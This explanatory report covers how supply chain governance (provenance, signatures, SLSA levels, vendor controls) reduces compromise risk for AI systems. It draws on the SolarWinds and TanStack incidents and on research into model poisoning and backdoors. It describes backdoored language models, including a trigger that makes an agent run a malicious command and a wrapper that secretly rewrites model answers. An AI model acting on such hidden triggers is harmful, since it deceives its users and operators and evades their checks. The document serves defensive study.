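# How supply chain governance for AI systems reduces but cannot eliminate the risk of compromise

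## What an AI system is built from, and what supply chain governance does

An AI system's supply chain is everything the system depends on from outside its operator: software, data, model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), services, and the people who maintain them. Supply chain governance is the rules, checks and contracts an operator uses to decide what to accept from suppliers, monitor what it has accepted, and respond when a component turns out to be bad. It mainly addresses compromise, which means an unauthorised change to a component, or unauthorised control of a component or its supplier. Attackers like to target suppliers because compromising one can give them access to all of its customers.

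### From training data to tools

A company might want a chatbot on its website to answer questions about orders and returns. It could pick an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and run it on rented machines. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance of March 2026 from the cyber security agencies of eight countries, divides what such a company depends on into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services.

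The chain starts with training data, which the company will probably never see. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) distinguishes the people who create data, the hosts who store it, the aggregators who define a collection, and the users who train on it. An aggregator does not have to store the data, and a host may not know that its pages belong to a dataset. An attacker may therefore be able to plant training examples by controlling some of the pages in the collection, without breaking into the model developer's systems.

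The weights often reach the company through a middleman. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Among models released between August 2024 and August 2025, three groups that mostly repackage other people's models, for example by compressing them to run on smaller machines, accounted for over 22% of downloads, more than Chinese developers (17.1%) or American ones (15.8%). The model may also be derived from another model. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) mapped 3,859 applications on Hugging Face and found that 42.8% of the models they used directly were derived from another model. About 90% of all the models in the map traced back to 161 models.

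An attacker could compromise the developer, the repackager, or either one's account on the site. The file can also carry ordinary malicious code alongside the weights. In February 2024, researchers found roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*).

To run the weights, the company needs software packages: an inference engine that loads the model and produces answers, a library that assembles prompts, and perhaps a gateway that routes requests among several models. Volunteers and companies publish these on public registries such as PyPI, the main one for Python. Each package pulls in others that it needs, which become the company's transitive dependencies. An attacker can take over a publisher's account, corrupt its release pipeline (the automated system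 that builds, approves and publishes its software), or upload a package under a confusingly similar name. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, was compromised early in 2026 and again in October. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in the October attack, hackers used compromised access tokens to both push and approve malicious packages.

The company then packs everything into a container image, a file that bundles an application with the libraries and system software it needs. Teams commonly start from a ready-made base image, such as one from the chip maker Nvidia, and a change to the base reaches every image built on it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no single list covers everything in the finished image.

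Hosting adds a cloud provider and a layer of services around the model. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), much of this software is young, changes fast and runs outside hardened environments. Failures there tend to come from ordinary mistakes, such as an inference server with no authentication, which lets a stranger use expensive processors, copy the model or tamper with it, or a configuration file left public on the web, which exposes the keys to other services.

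The last components are the tools that the chatbot calls while it works, such as the order database, a search index over the help pages, or a courier's tracking service. Outside suppliers write many of the connectors to these tools. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists plug-ins, tool manifests (files that describe a tool to the model) and agent skills among the entry points for attackers. A tampered tool can do damage even if the model's weights are unchanged, because the model may treat text that the tool returns as an instruction.

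### How large the chain is

Cesarano and Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, measured the software part of an AI system's supply chain. They listed the jobs an AI system needs done, from ingesting data to serving answers, and had a language model propose open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production. The final list had 48 projects, with at least one for every job, and they fixed each project at one released version. They then resolved each project's dependencies with the native package manager for its programming language and counted lines of code, leaving out comments, blank lines and generated files.

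The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies and resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages add another 309 million, for a total of roughly 392 million. Each line that someone deliberately chose therefore brings in, on average, nearly four more through dependencies. Shared infrastructure, such as container and monitoring software, accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines, and a compromise there can affect data pipelines, training and serving at once.

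This inventory does not measure risk. Its total is too high for the chatbot company, which downloads a finished model and doesn't need the training software. It is too low in other ways, because it omits the transitive dependencies of C and C++ components and anything a system loads only when it runs, such as graphics drivers. The number of packages also differs from the number of suppliers, since one maintainer can publish dozens. And the figures don't show which packages have flaws, how carefully their maintainers guard their accounts, or how much of the code a given product executes. But the inventory is large enough that nobody at the chatbot company could read all the code, so the company has to rely on evidence other than its own inspection.

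### What people can read and what comes out of training

A reviewer can, at least in principle, inspect many artefacts (files that people distribute and use). Cesarano and Monperrus use the term "symbolic" for these artefacts, whose behaviour follows from explicit instructions, such as scripts, prompt templates and container images. A reviewer who compares two versions of a script can see which lines changed and work out what the change does. Model weights and their derivatives are trained artefacts, whose behaviour depends on numbers produced by an optimisation process. Comparing two versions of these shows that many numbers changed, but the reviewer learns almost nothing about what the model will now do.

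A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A company that has the right hash from a source it trusts can therefore check its download against it. Hash checks work on the files of trained artefacts, as Cesarano and Monperrus accept, although an earlier passage in their paper implies that they don't work for trained artefacts at all. But a matching hash doesn't show how the file was made. NCSC New Zealand similarly warns that a hash check on a dataset detects only changes made since publication.

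With ordinary software, a second party can detect tampering by rebuilding the program from its source code under the same conditions and comparing hashes. Training does not repeat exactly, because the order in which processors finish their work and the way they round numbers introduce small differences that build up over millions of steps. Even two runs without tampering therefore give different weights, so nobody outside the developer can confirm by repeating the training that the chatbot's weights came from the data and procedure the developer describes. This is the verifiability gap, one of four gaps the KTH paper identifies between AI systems and ordinary software.

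Versioning is another problem. Package managers can record the exact version of every package in a product, so a team can restore last month's versions if this month's fail, but they don't record the dependencies specific to AI systems. An adapter, a small add-on that adjusts a model's behaviour, works only with the exact base model it was trained against. A search index is valid only with the model that turned the documents into numbers. If the chatbot company updates that model without rebuilding the index, answers get worse and no error appears. A company that rents its model through a supplier's interface is even worse off, because the supplier can change the model, and the company can't restore the old version if the supplier no longer offers it.

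The observability gap arises because an AI system keeps giving plausible answers when one of its parts is faulty, whereas ordinary software tends to crash or show an error message that points to the faulty part. Suppose the chatbot's answers get worse over two weeks in which the company rebuilt the index, tightened a content filter and edited the prompt. Unless the company logged which version of each part produced each answer, it has no good way to tell which change was responsible, or whether the cause was an attack.

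The difficulty of tracing which datasets and models a model came from has already had consequences. In December 2023, as Cesarano and Monperrus recount, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand items of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory's report recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software connected the dataset to the models that descended from it, so nobody could list them all. Merging makes tracing harder because a merged model inherits from every model that went into it. Disclosure has also declined. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

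### Malicious changes and accidental flaws

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) defines AI security issues to include both adversarial and accidental conditions. That is reasonable for a survey of what goes wrong, but an operator has to distinguish between them because they need different protections.

A malicious change is one an attacker makes deliberately. In the SolarWinds case, the attacker got into the software company's build platform and inserted malicious behaviour during each build. A digital signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a certain key or identity approved an artefact, so a file that someone swapped or altered after approval fails the check. Changes made before approval, as at SolarWinds, are harder to catch. Signatures also don't catch accidental flaws, because a well-meaning developer signs the mistake along with everything else. SLSA, a public framework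 that grades how well a software build is protected and documented, explicitly excludes two risks from its scope: programmers who don't follow secure coding practices, and producers who are themselves malicious.

Patching, or installing the corrected version, is the main protection against flaws. Of the applications that Ma and colleagues examined, 49% depended on libraries with publicly known vulnerabilities, and 70% of those could have reduced their exposure by updating. Fixes already existed for all but 77 of the 1,229 distinct vulnerabilities. Most of these applications were public projects with few users, so a commercial product may well be better maintained, and a vulnerable library does harm only if an attacker can reach the faulty code through the application. Still, most of the known flaws in that sample were there because nobody had installed an update, though malicious releases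 also arrive as updates.

### The protections and the risk they leave

Supply chain governance uses three kinds of preventive protection. Provenance records show where an artefact came from and how its producer made it, so that a customer can refuse one with the wrong origin. Integrity protections, mainly hashes and signatures, let the customer confirm that the file it installs is the file the supplier approved. Vendor controls are the checks, contract terms and access limits that a customer applies to a supplier to make a compromise at the supplier less likely and less harmful.

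Two further families deal with what gets past these. Detection means noticing that a component or supplier has gone bad, and containment limits what that component can reach and cuts it off.

A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product, supports several of them at once. It is called an SBOM for software and an AIBOM for AI systems. SLSA compares it to the ingredient label on food, and compares its own framework to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the label believable. Sheh and Geappen note that the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for a model's training datasets and origin. The list doesn't stop attacks by itself, but when a package turns out to be bad, a company with an accurate list can find every product that contains it in minutes instead of having to search for them.

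Whatever remains once all of this is in place is the residual risk. NIST's *risk*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats risk as a function of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, and NIST's *residual risk* is the portion left after an organisation has applied its security measures. The simplest such function is a product:

residual risk = likelihood of a compromise, with controls in place × loss if it happens, with controls in place

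Suppose that without controls the chatbot company faces a 10% chance per year of a compromise that would cost it $2 million, an expected loss of $200,000 a year. Preventive controls reduce the chance to 4%, and the expected loss to $80,000. Detection and containment reduce the cost of an incident to $500,000, and the expected loss to $20,000. Together, these controls remove 90% of the risk. The company cannot remove the rest, because it cannot reduce the likelihood or the loss to zero while it runs other people's code on systems that matter to it.

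Multiplying the likelihood of a compromise by its cost can mislead. A 4% chance of losing $500,000 and a 0.04% chance of losing $50 million both come to $20,000 a year, but a company that could absorb the smaller loss and would go under from the larger one should not treat them as equal. The likelihood is also much harder to estimate than the cost. A company can make a fair estimate of what a week without its chatbot would cost, but it can't work out the chance that one of its software packages will turn malicious this year from a count of its dependencies, however complete.

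## Provenance records and signatures

When the chatbot company installs a new package, a digital signature is evidence of who approved the file, and a provenance record is evidence of how it was made. Modern release systems produce both in one process.

### How a signed release works

Suppose a developer of the company's inference engine proposes a change to the source code for a new version, and another developer reviews it and merges it into the main branch, the copy used for releases. The source track in version 1.2 of SLSA covers this step. It records whether the branch's protections were on, whether the change got the required reviews, and which accounts took part.

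Next, a build platform, typically a hosted service such as GitHub Actions, fetches the source and its dependencies, compiles and tests the code, and packs the result into a file. The release pipeline then computes the file's hash.

Signing used to require a long-lived private key, and anyone who stole it could sign as the developer until somebody noticed. Sigstore, a free public signing service, relies instead on identities that people and pipelines already have. The build platform gives the running job a token that identifies its repository and workflow (the script the platform runs). Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties a newly made key to that workflow and expires after about ten minutes. The job signs with the key and then discards it.

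The job signs an attestation, a statement about an artefact. The usual format comes from in-toto, a project that represents the steps of a supply chain as signed data. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes its three parts: the subjects, which are the artefacts the statement is about; the predicate type, which gives the kind of statement; and the predicate, which holds the content. In build provenance, the subject is the new file, identified by its hash, and the predicate covers the builder, the source and the build settings. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where it is very hard to delete or change an entry unnoticed. Maintainers can search the log for signatures in their project's name that they didn't make.

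Finally, the chatbot company's installer should confirm that the downloaded file's hash matches the one in the attestation, that the signature is valid, and that the signer is the one it expected, down to the repository and workflow. Checking the signer matters most, because anyone can get a Sigstore certificate in their own name and use it to produce a valid signature.

According to Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, a valid signature shows only that a particular signer produced a particular statement and that nobody has changed it since. The statement may still be incomplete or false.

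### What each SLSA level adds

The harder a provenance record would have been to fake, the more a customer can rely on it. SLSA's Build track grades this difficulty in levels, starting at Level 0, which means no protection.

| Level | Requirement | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build Level 1 | A provenance record exists | Mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong version of the source | Deliberate forgery, which is trivial |
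| Build Level 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Changes to the file after the build | Interference with the build itself |
| Build Level 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Most tampering during the build | Malicious source code, or an attacker who controls the platform |

SLSA Level 2 requires little more than moving the build to a suitable host. Level 3 usually requires significant changes to the build platform, and SLSA recommends it for most software releases.

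Levels 2 and 3 differ mainly in whom the customer trusts. At Level 2, as SLSA explains, the customer trusts every developer who can influence the pipeline, because the platform's signature covers whatever happened inside the build. At Level 3, the customer trusts the platform instead. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow written by someone else, so the customer trusts whoever controls that workflow.

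### Signing model weights

A model release is usually a folder containing several large weight files and smaller files for the settings and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units the model can process). Signing tools treat the folder as one object. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the tool hashes each file, writes the paths and hashes into a manifest, and signs the manifest. If any listed file changes, its hash no longer matches the one in the signed manifest.

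The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that also hosts Sigstore, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). A standard format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one OMS signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The signature is stored in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the model, and it works with Sigstore or a company's existing keys.

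Model size is a practical obstacle to checking signatures. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor takes several minutes. A company that checks dozens of model variants a day would notice the delay. Spoczynski and Melara, who both work at Intel Labs, propose hashing on graphics processors instead. Another obstacle is that models keep changing after release. Fine-tuning or compression produces new files, which need a new signature. If the chatbot company downloads a compressed copy from a repackager, the original developer's signature doesn't match it, and the company has to decide whether to trust the repackager's signature.

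Adoption in 2026 is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) adds that Google's Kaggle, a model-sharing site, has also integrated the format. In March 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published guidance that sets out maturity levels for model signing. Researchers describe much patchier adoption outside such catalogues. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) write that developers rarely bind claims about a model's data, code and security scans cryptographically to the model's files. This is their judgement, not a count, but it fits the decline in disclosure that Longpre and colleagues measured.

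### Where in the process the attacker gets in

Signature checks catch some kinds of tampering almost perfectly and others not at all, depending on when the tampering happens.

If an attacker breaks into a download site and alters a signed file, the signature check fails, because no one has enough computing power to find a malicious file with the same hash. To pass the check, the attacker would need a new signature from the right identity. This protection is as strong as the cryptography, provided that the customer runs the check.

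If an attacker alters the build before it is signed, the signature check still passes. The SolarWinds attackers worked from inside the build platform, and the company signed the tampered updates with its own certificate. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers installed them. The signature accurately showed that the files came from SolarWinds. Build Level 3 makes this kind of attack harder for someone who controls only one build job or one developer's account, but it gives no such assurance against an attacker who controls the platform itself.

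The check also passes if a thief uses a stolen identity that has permission to release. One of the malicious LiteLLM releases of 2026 carried a valid signature. Short-lived certificates help somewhat, since there is no long-lived key to steal and reuse for months, and the public log keeps a record that investigators can find later. A customer can make the attack harder by requiring provenance from the project's pipeline as well as a signature. The thief then has to get the change through code review, and one stolen account may not be enough for that.

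### Unsigned files beside signed weights

A signature covers only the files in its manifest. A model normally has a wrapper, which is code that turns the user's question into a prompt and formats the answer. The wrapper reads its settings from a configuration file, a short text file that developers edit freely and often leave out of the manifest.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested what an attacker could do with these two files alone. In their scenario, the attacker adds an altered wrapper and configuration file to a clean model and uploads the set to a public site. The wrapper contains a hidden marker. The configuration file contains a hash of the marker, computed with a secret key, and a hash of the wrapper. Each time the wrapper runs, it recomputes both hashes. If both match, it changes the model's answer before the user sees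 it. Otherwise, it passes the answer on unchanged. The attack is "conjunctive" because both conditions have to hold. Someone who inspects only the configuration file sees two meaningless strings of characters, and scanning only the wrapper reveals just half of the condition.

The researchers compared this design with a clean deployment and with simpler versions that put the trigger in only one of the files, where an inspector could find it more easily. They tested it on fifteen open and closed models, some of which also handle images. The attack added a harmless banner to the answer. The hidden condition worked as designed every time, and on the five main models the altered output reached the user in 91% to 100% of cases. Accuracy on standard tests barely changed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 13.7% to 13.4%, so a routine quality test would not have revealed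 the attack.

When the weights and packages were signed but the wrapper and configuration file were not, the altered output still reached the user in 75% to 82% of cases. The rates below 100% should not be attributed to signing. Arif and colleagues list partial signing among the defences that don't block the mechanism, and they attribute the lower rates to differences in how tasks format, parse and filter the output.

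Signing the whole bundle stops the attack if the operator verifies the bundle when the model runs, because an altered wrapper no longer matches the manifest. Arif and colleagues argue this from how signatures work and did not measure it, which seems reasonable. However, the attacker in their scenario uploads a complete bundle and could sign all of it under another name, so the operator is safe only if it requires a signature from the original developer or someone else it has reason to trust. Arif and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in a defence of their own, where checking the wrapper's hash against a trusted reference at run time is useless if the reference is malicious.

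The two-part trigger is also less practical than the success rates suggest, since the attacker must get the secret key to wherever the wrapper runs. But a cruder attack could work without the key, because an unsigned wrapper can rewrite a signed model's answers. The OMS format can already cover wrapper files if publishers include them.

### The TanStack compromise

On 11 May 2026 an attacker interfered with a TanStack build and used the build's identity to publish, all in a single operation. TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. It builds its releases on GitHub Actions and publishes them on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces the account that Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote the same day.

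The attacker made a fork, a personal copy of TanStack's repository, and renamed it so that it wouldn't appear in searches for forks. At about 10:49 UTC on 11 May, the attacker opened a pull request, a proposal to merge changes, with a title that suggested routine tidying. GitHub can require a maintainer's approval before a new contributor's code runs, but one of TanStack's workflows, which measured the size of the libraries, used a trigger that skips this approval. The workflow built and ran the attacker's code.

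That code planted malicious files in the project's build cache, a store of downloaded dependencies that later jobs reuse to save time. The workflow's author had tried to restrict the workflow to read-only permissions, but those permissions don't govern writes to the cache, and GitHub let the test job share a cache with the release job. At 11:31 the attacker removed every change from the pull request, closed it and deleted the branch, but the malicious files remained in the cache.

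Almost eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated, legitimate fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned cache, and the attacker's code ran inside a job that had permission to publish. The code took the job's identity token from the machine's memory and sent packages directly to npm. TanStack's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed. A minute later, another merge started another release, with the same outcome.

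npm received the first batch at 19:20 and the last at 19:26. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) gives the total as 84 malicious versions in six minutes, or two for each package. They carried cryptographically valid attestations, and according to the advisory in OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the attacker had not modified the publishing workflow at all.

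Installing any of these versions ran a program that collected credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) for cloud services, GitHub and npm. The program then looked for other packages that the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. According to SLSA, the malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some in the namespace of the French AI developer Mistral. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reported that the attack hit it on the same day, and OpenAI also had to respond.

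An outside researcher raised the alarm at about 19:50. TanStack had no alert of its own on new releases. By 21:00 its maintainers had scanned all 295 of their packages and begun to mark the bad versions, but they could not withdraw most of them, because npm doesn't let publishers remove a package that other packages depend on. They had to ask npm's staff to remove them, which TanStack says adds hours during which people can still install the malware. The exposure therefore lasted much longer than the six minutes the publishing took.

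### Did provenance fail?

On one reading, provenance failed to do what customers wanted it to do. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) points out that, from npm's side, these were legitimate releases with signatures and provenance. The attestations gave the correct repository, workflow and branch, so a customer who ran every check in the sequence above would have accepted the malware released in those six minutes.

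Several news reports described the packages as carrying valid Build Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project replied that the attestations were sound but the build platform was not, and that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 forbids three things that happened in this attack: one build poisoned a cache that another build used, a build accessed its own signing secrets, and one build influenced the environment of a later one. A platform that met Level 3 would have prevented the attack by blocking the poisoned cache.

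SLSA is right that Level 3 did not fail, because TanStack's builds never had Level 3. But while the attestations accurately identified a GitHub-hosted builder, customers had to know separately which level that builder met, and even reporters covering the attack got this wrong. SLSA also concedes that the workflow setting that let the attacker in lies outside its framework, and that attackers can use the same mistake for other purposes, such as stealing publishing credentials. A rule that accepts packages only from the expected builder would not have helped, because the packages came from that builder.

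Both release runs failed, yet packages appeared on npm while they were running. An alert on that combination could have caught the attack within minutes, because the attacker was careless. TanStack considers it lucky that the malicious code broke the tests, and thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

TanStack repaired its pipeline rather than its signatures. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that the maintainers removed the dangerous trigger, turned off the caches and pinned every external build component to an exact version.

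### Thompson's argument about trusted tools

Moving to Level 3 means relying on the build platform and the tools it runs. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, argued that such a tool can hide its own corruption.

Thompson's example was a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. Suppose someone alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. The login program's source looks clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will find the alteration. So the attacker also makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker builds this version once, installs it, and restores the clean source. Anyone who later rebuilds the compiler from clean source has to use the corrupt compiler, and gets another corrupt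 compiler. Reading the source will never reveal the alterations, because they now exist only in the compiled program.

Signing doesn't help here either. The corrupt compiler makes the same hidden change in every build, and the platform signs each one correctly.

One defense is reproducible builds, in which independent parties build the same source and compare hashes. This catches tampering on a single build platform, including the kind that hit SolarWinds and TanStack. SLSA recommends such "rebuilders" because a poisoned cache at the original project doesn't reach them. But if all the rebuilders use the same corrupt compiler, they will produce the same corrupt file, and their hashes will match.

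David A. Wheeler, a security researcher, worked out a reply to that problem in the 2000s, called diverse double-compiling. Write c(s) for the program that comes from compiling source s with compiler c. Let A be the suspect compiler and S its published source, and suppose that A reproduces itself, so that A(S) = A. The tester then takes an unrelated compiler, T, and computes

B = T(S), and then C = B(S).

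B will not match A byte for byte, because T generates machine code differently. But if A is clean, B and A come from the same source and should produce the same output when given S, so C should equal A exactly. If A contains Thompson's trick and T does not, C will be clean and the comparison will fail. To pass the test, the attacker would also have had to plant a matching trick in T, and the tester can repeat the test with other compilers. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source.

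### Why the replies don't transfer to training

In machine learning, the training software is roughly like a compiler, the training data like source code, and the weights like the finished program. Checks that depend on exact comparison fail here because even training runs that nobody has tampered with give different weights. Accepting weights that are merely close wouldn't solve this, because a small difference might be harmless rounding or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker chose.

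Wheeler's method also depends on the definition of the programming language, which specifies what a given piece of source code should do and so lets a tester check one compiler against another. No comparable definition specifies what a model should do after training on a given dataset. Two independent training systems would produce models that answer many questions differently, and a tester couldn't tell which differences were suspicious. If the attacker planted the backdoor through the data, repeating the training faithfully would reproduce it. Few outsiders have the data or the computing power to repeat a large training run anyway.

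Some later steps are easier to check. For simple forms of compression, the same version of a tool gives the same output each time, so a company that doubts a repackager can compress the original weights itself and compare hashes.

For training, the realistic substitute is a signed record. Tan and colleagues propose that developers attest to the data, code, software environment, settings and hardware behind a model, and tie those claims to the hash of the weights. An automatic check at the customer's end would then admit, quarantine or block the model. Their position paper includes a plan for testing but no results yet, and they acknowledge that such checks can't rule out a backdoor. The claims are also only as reliable as the developer who makes them. Hardware that measures and signs what it runs could provide stronger evidence, but customers would then have to trust the chip maker, which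 is the kind of dependence Thompson warned about.

### What signing makes harder

Signing prevents several easy attacks. Anyone who controls a download site or a network connection can replace an unsigned file, and the customer may never find out. If the file is signed, the attacker also needs the publisher's identity or access to its build.

Provenance records also make it harder to pass off an impostor package as the real one. In a dependency confusion attack, the attacker publishes a package under a name that a company uses internally, and the company's installer fetches the attacker's version. The attacker can copy the name and description but, according to SLSA, can't produce provenance from a repository that someone else controls. Build Level 2 is enough for this protection.

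At Level 2, an employee who wants to secretly alter a release has to attack the build deliberately, which deters people who could lose their job or face prosecution. A public log adds to the deterrent because anyone can inspect every signature made in the project's name.

Requiring provenance helps most against stolen passwords and upload tokens. A thief with one stolen npm token can reach every customer who accepts any package published under the right name, but must also break into the project's pipeline to reach customers who require provenance from it. TanStack's attacker did that by combining three separate weaknesses, and TanStack says the attack would have failed if any one of them had been missing. The malware that followed could spread more easily, by using npm tokens from its victims' machines to republish their packages. A package published from a laptop in this way has no provenance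 from the project's pipeline, so customers who required it would have rejected the package.

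## Hidden changes in model weights and training data

An open-weight model that the chatbot company downloads may include ordinary malicious code, or its weights may contain a backdoor that a certain input triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malicious code as a familiar problem, with malware scanning as part of the first line of defence. Backdoors are harder to detect because the model has learned the bad behaviour, so there is no malicious code for a scanner to find.

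### Code that runs when a model loads

Many models, especially older ones, come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk, and a pickle file is a small program that Python runs to rebuild the saved object. One instruction in the file fetches a function by name and another calls it. A harmless model file uses these instructions to rebuild arrays of numbers, but they can call almost any function on the machine, including one that runs system commands, so whoever writes the file can run code on the computer of anyone who loads it.

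The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, removes this route. The file starts with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array, and the rest is raw numbers. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker can't make the loader run code unless the loader has a bug. PyTorch, the library behind most open models, has also made pickle safer. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it by default calls only functions on an approved list when loading a pickle file.

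Safetensors protects only the weight files, but some releases also include Python code that the model needs to run. Tan and colleagues therefore want publishers to declare any custom code or loaders as well as the file format. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The team's automatic check quarantines the model and triggers a request for a version in a safe format. The team can also load the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and watch whether it starts other programs or attempts network connections.

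Public hubs scan uploaded models. Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face, reported in April 2025 that it had checked 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Scanners flag any call that an attacker could misuse, and many of these calls have harmless explanations, so the figures are not counts of attacks. Researchers have confirmed far fewer malicious models, including about a hundred disclosed in February 2024.

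Scanners also miss some malicious files. In February 2025, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged. Their pickle files were broken partway through, so the scanner could not process them properly. Python follows a pickle file's instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before it reached the broken part. A company is safer refusing all pickle files than relying on a scan.

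### How little data a poisoner needs

If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data, saves it as safetensors, computes the hash and signs it, the chatbot company's download will pass every check. A matching hash rules out later changes to the weights, but not a backdoor introduced during training, and the verifiability gap keeps the company from repeating the training to check.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker who plants pages on the public web had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would take an unrealistic number of pages for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

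The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (learned numbers). Larger models got proportionally more text, so the largest saw over 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted a model that wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as noticeable damage.

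The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The same pattern appeared with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. It also held when fine-tuning data was poisoned to make a model comply with harmful requests, even as the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

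However, writing gibberish is a narrow and fairly harmless behaviour. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They found that more training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests whether a more dangerous backdoor can survive the entire training process. The model is an agent that can run commands on a computer, and the backdoor makes it run a malicious one. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the backdoor survived every later stage, including reinforcement learning for tool use, and didn't make the model worse at ordinary tasks. The trigger could be an ordinary string that a user types for an innocent reason, so the attacker doesn't have to get it into the prompt.

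When the poisoning rate was much lower, at 2,500 documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single run of a 4-billion-parameter model. That is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. To poison 0.1% of the corpus, an attacker would need roughly half a million documents of the same length. So 250 documents may be enough to plant a backdoor in a raw model, but that figure is a poor estimate of how many a useful backdoor in a finished agent would require. A 1.4% success rate could still be useful to an attacker who can try many times.

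### The 2022 theorem on undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that in some cases no practical test, however thorough, can find a backdoor in a model.

In the theorem from "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models", the attacker is the trainer. For example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model is accurate on the bank's test cases, but the trainer keeps a secret key for altering any application slightly so that the model approves it. The trainer could sell this service to applicants.

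More formally, let h be the classifier that honest training would produce, with the answers +1 and −1. The attacker produces a different classifier, h̃, together with a key. Given any input x, the key lets the attacker compute a nearby input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model h̃ from the honestly trained model h appreciably better than guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability against two kinds of tester.

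If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that a black-box tester, who can only submit inputs and read the answers, cannot feasibly find it. The altered classifier processes each input as a message with a possible signature attached, and checks the signature while computing its normal answer. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns the attacker's answer instead. Without the attacker's signing key, finding an input that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. The construction does not hide the signature check, so someone who can inspect the model's internals might notice it.

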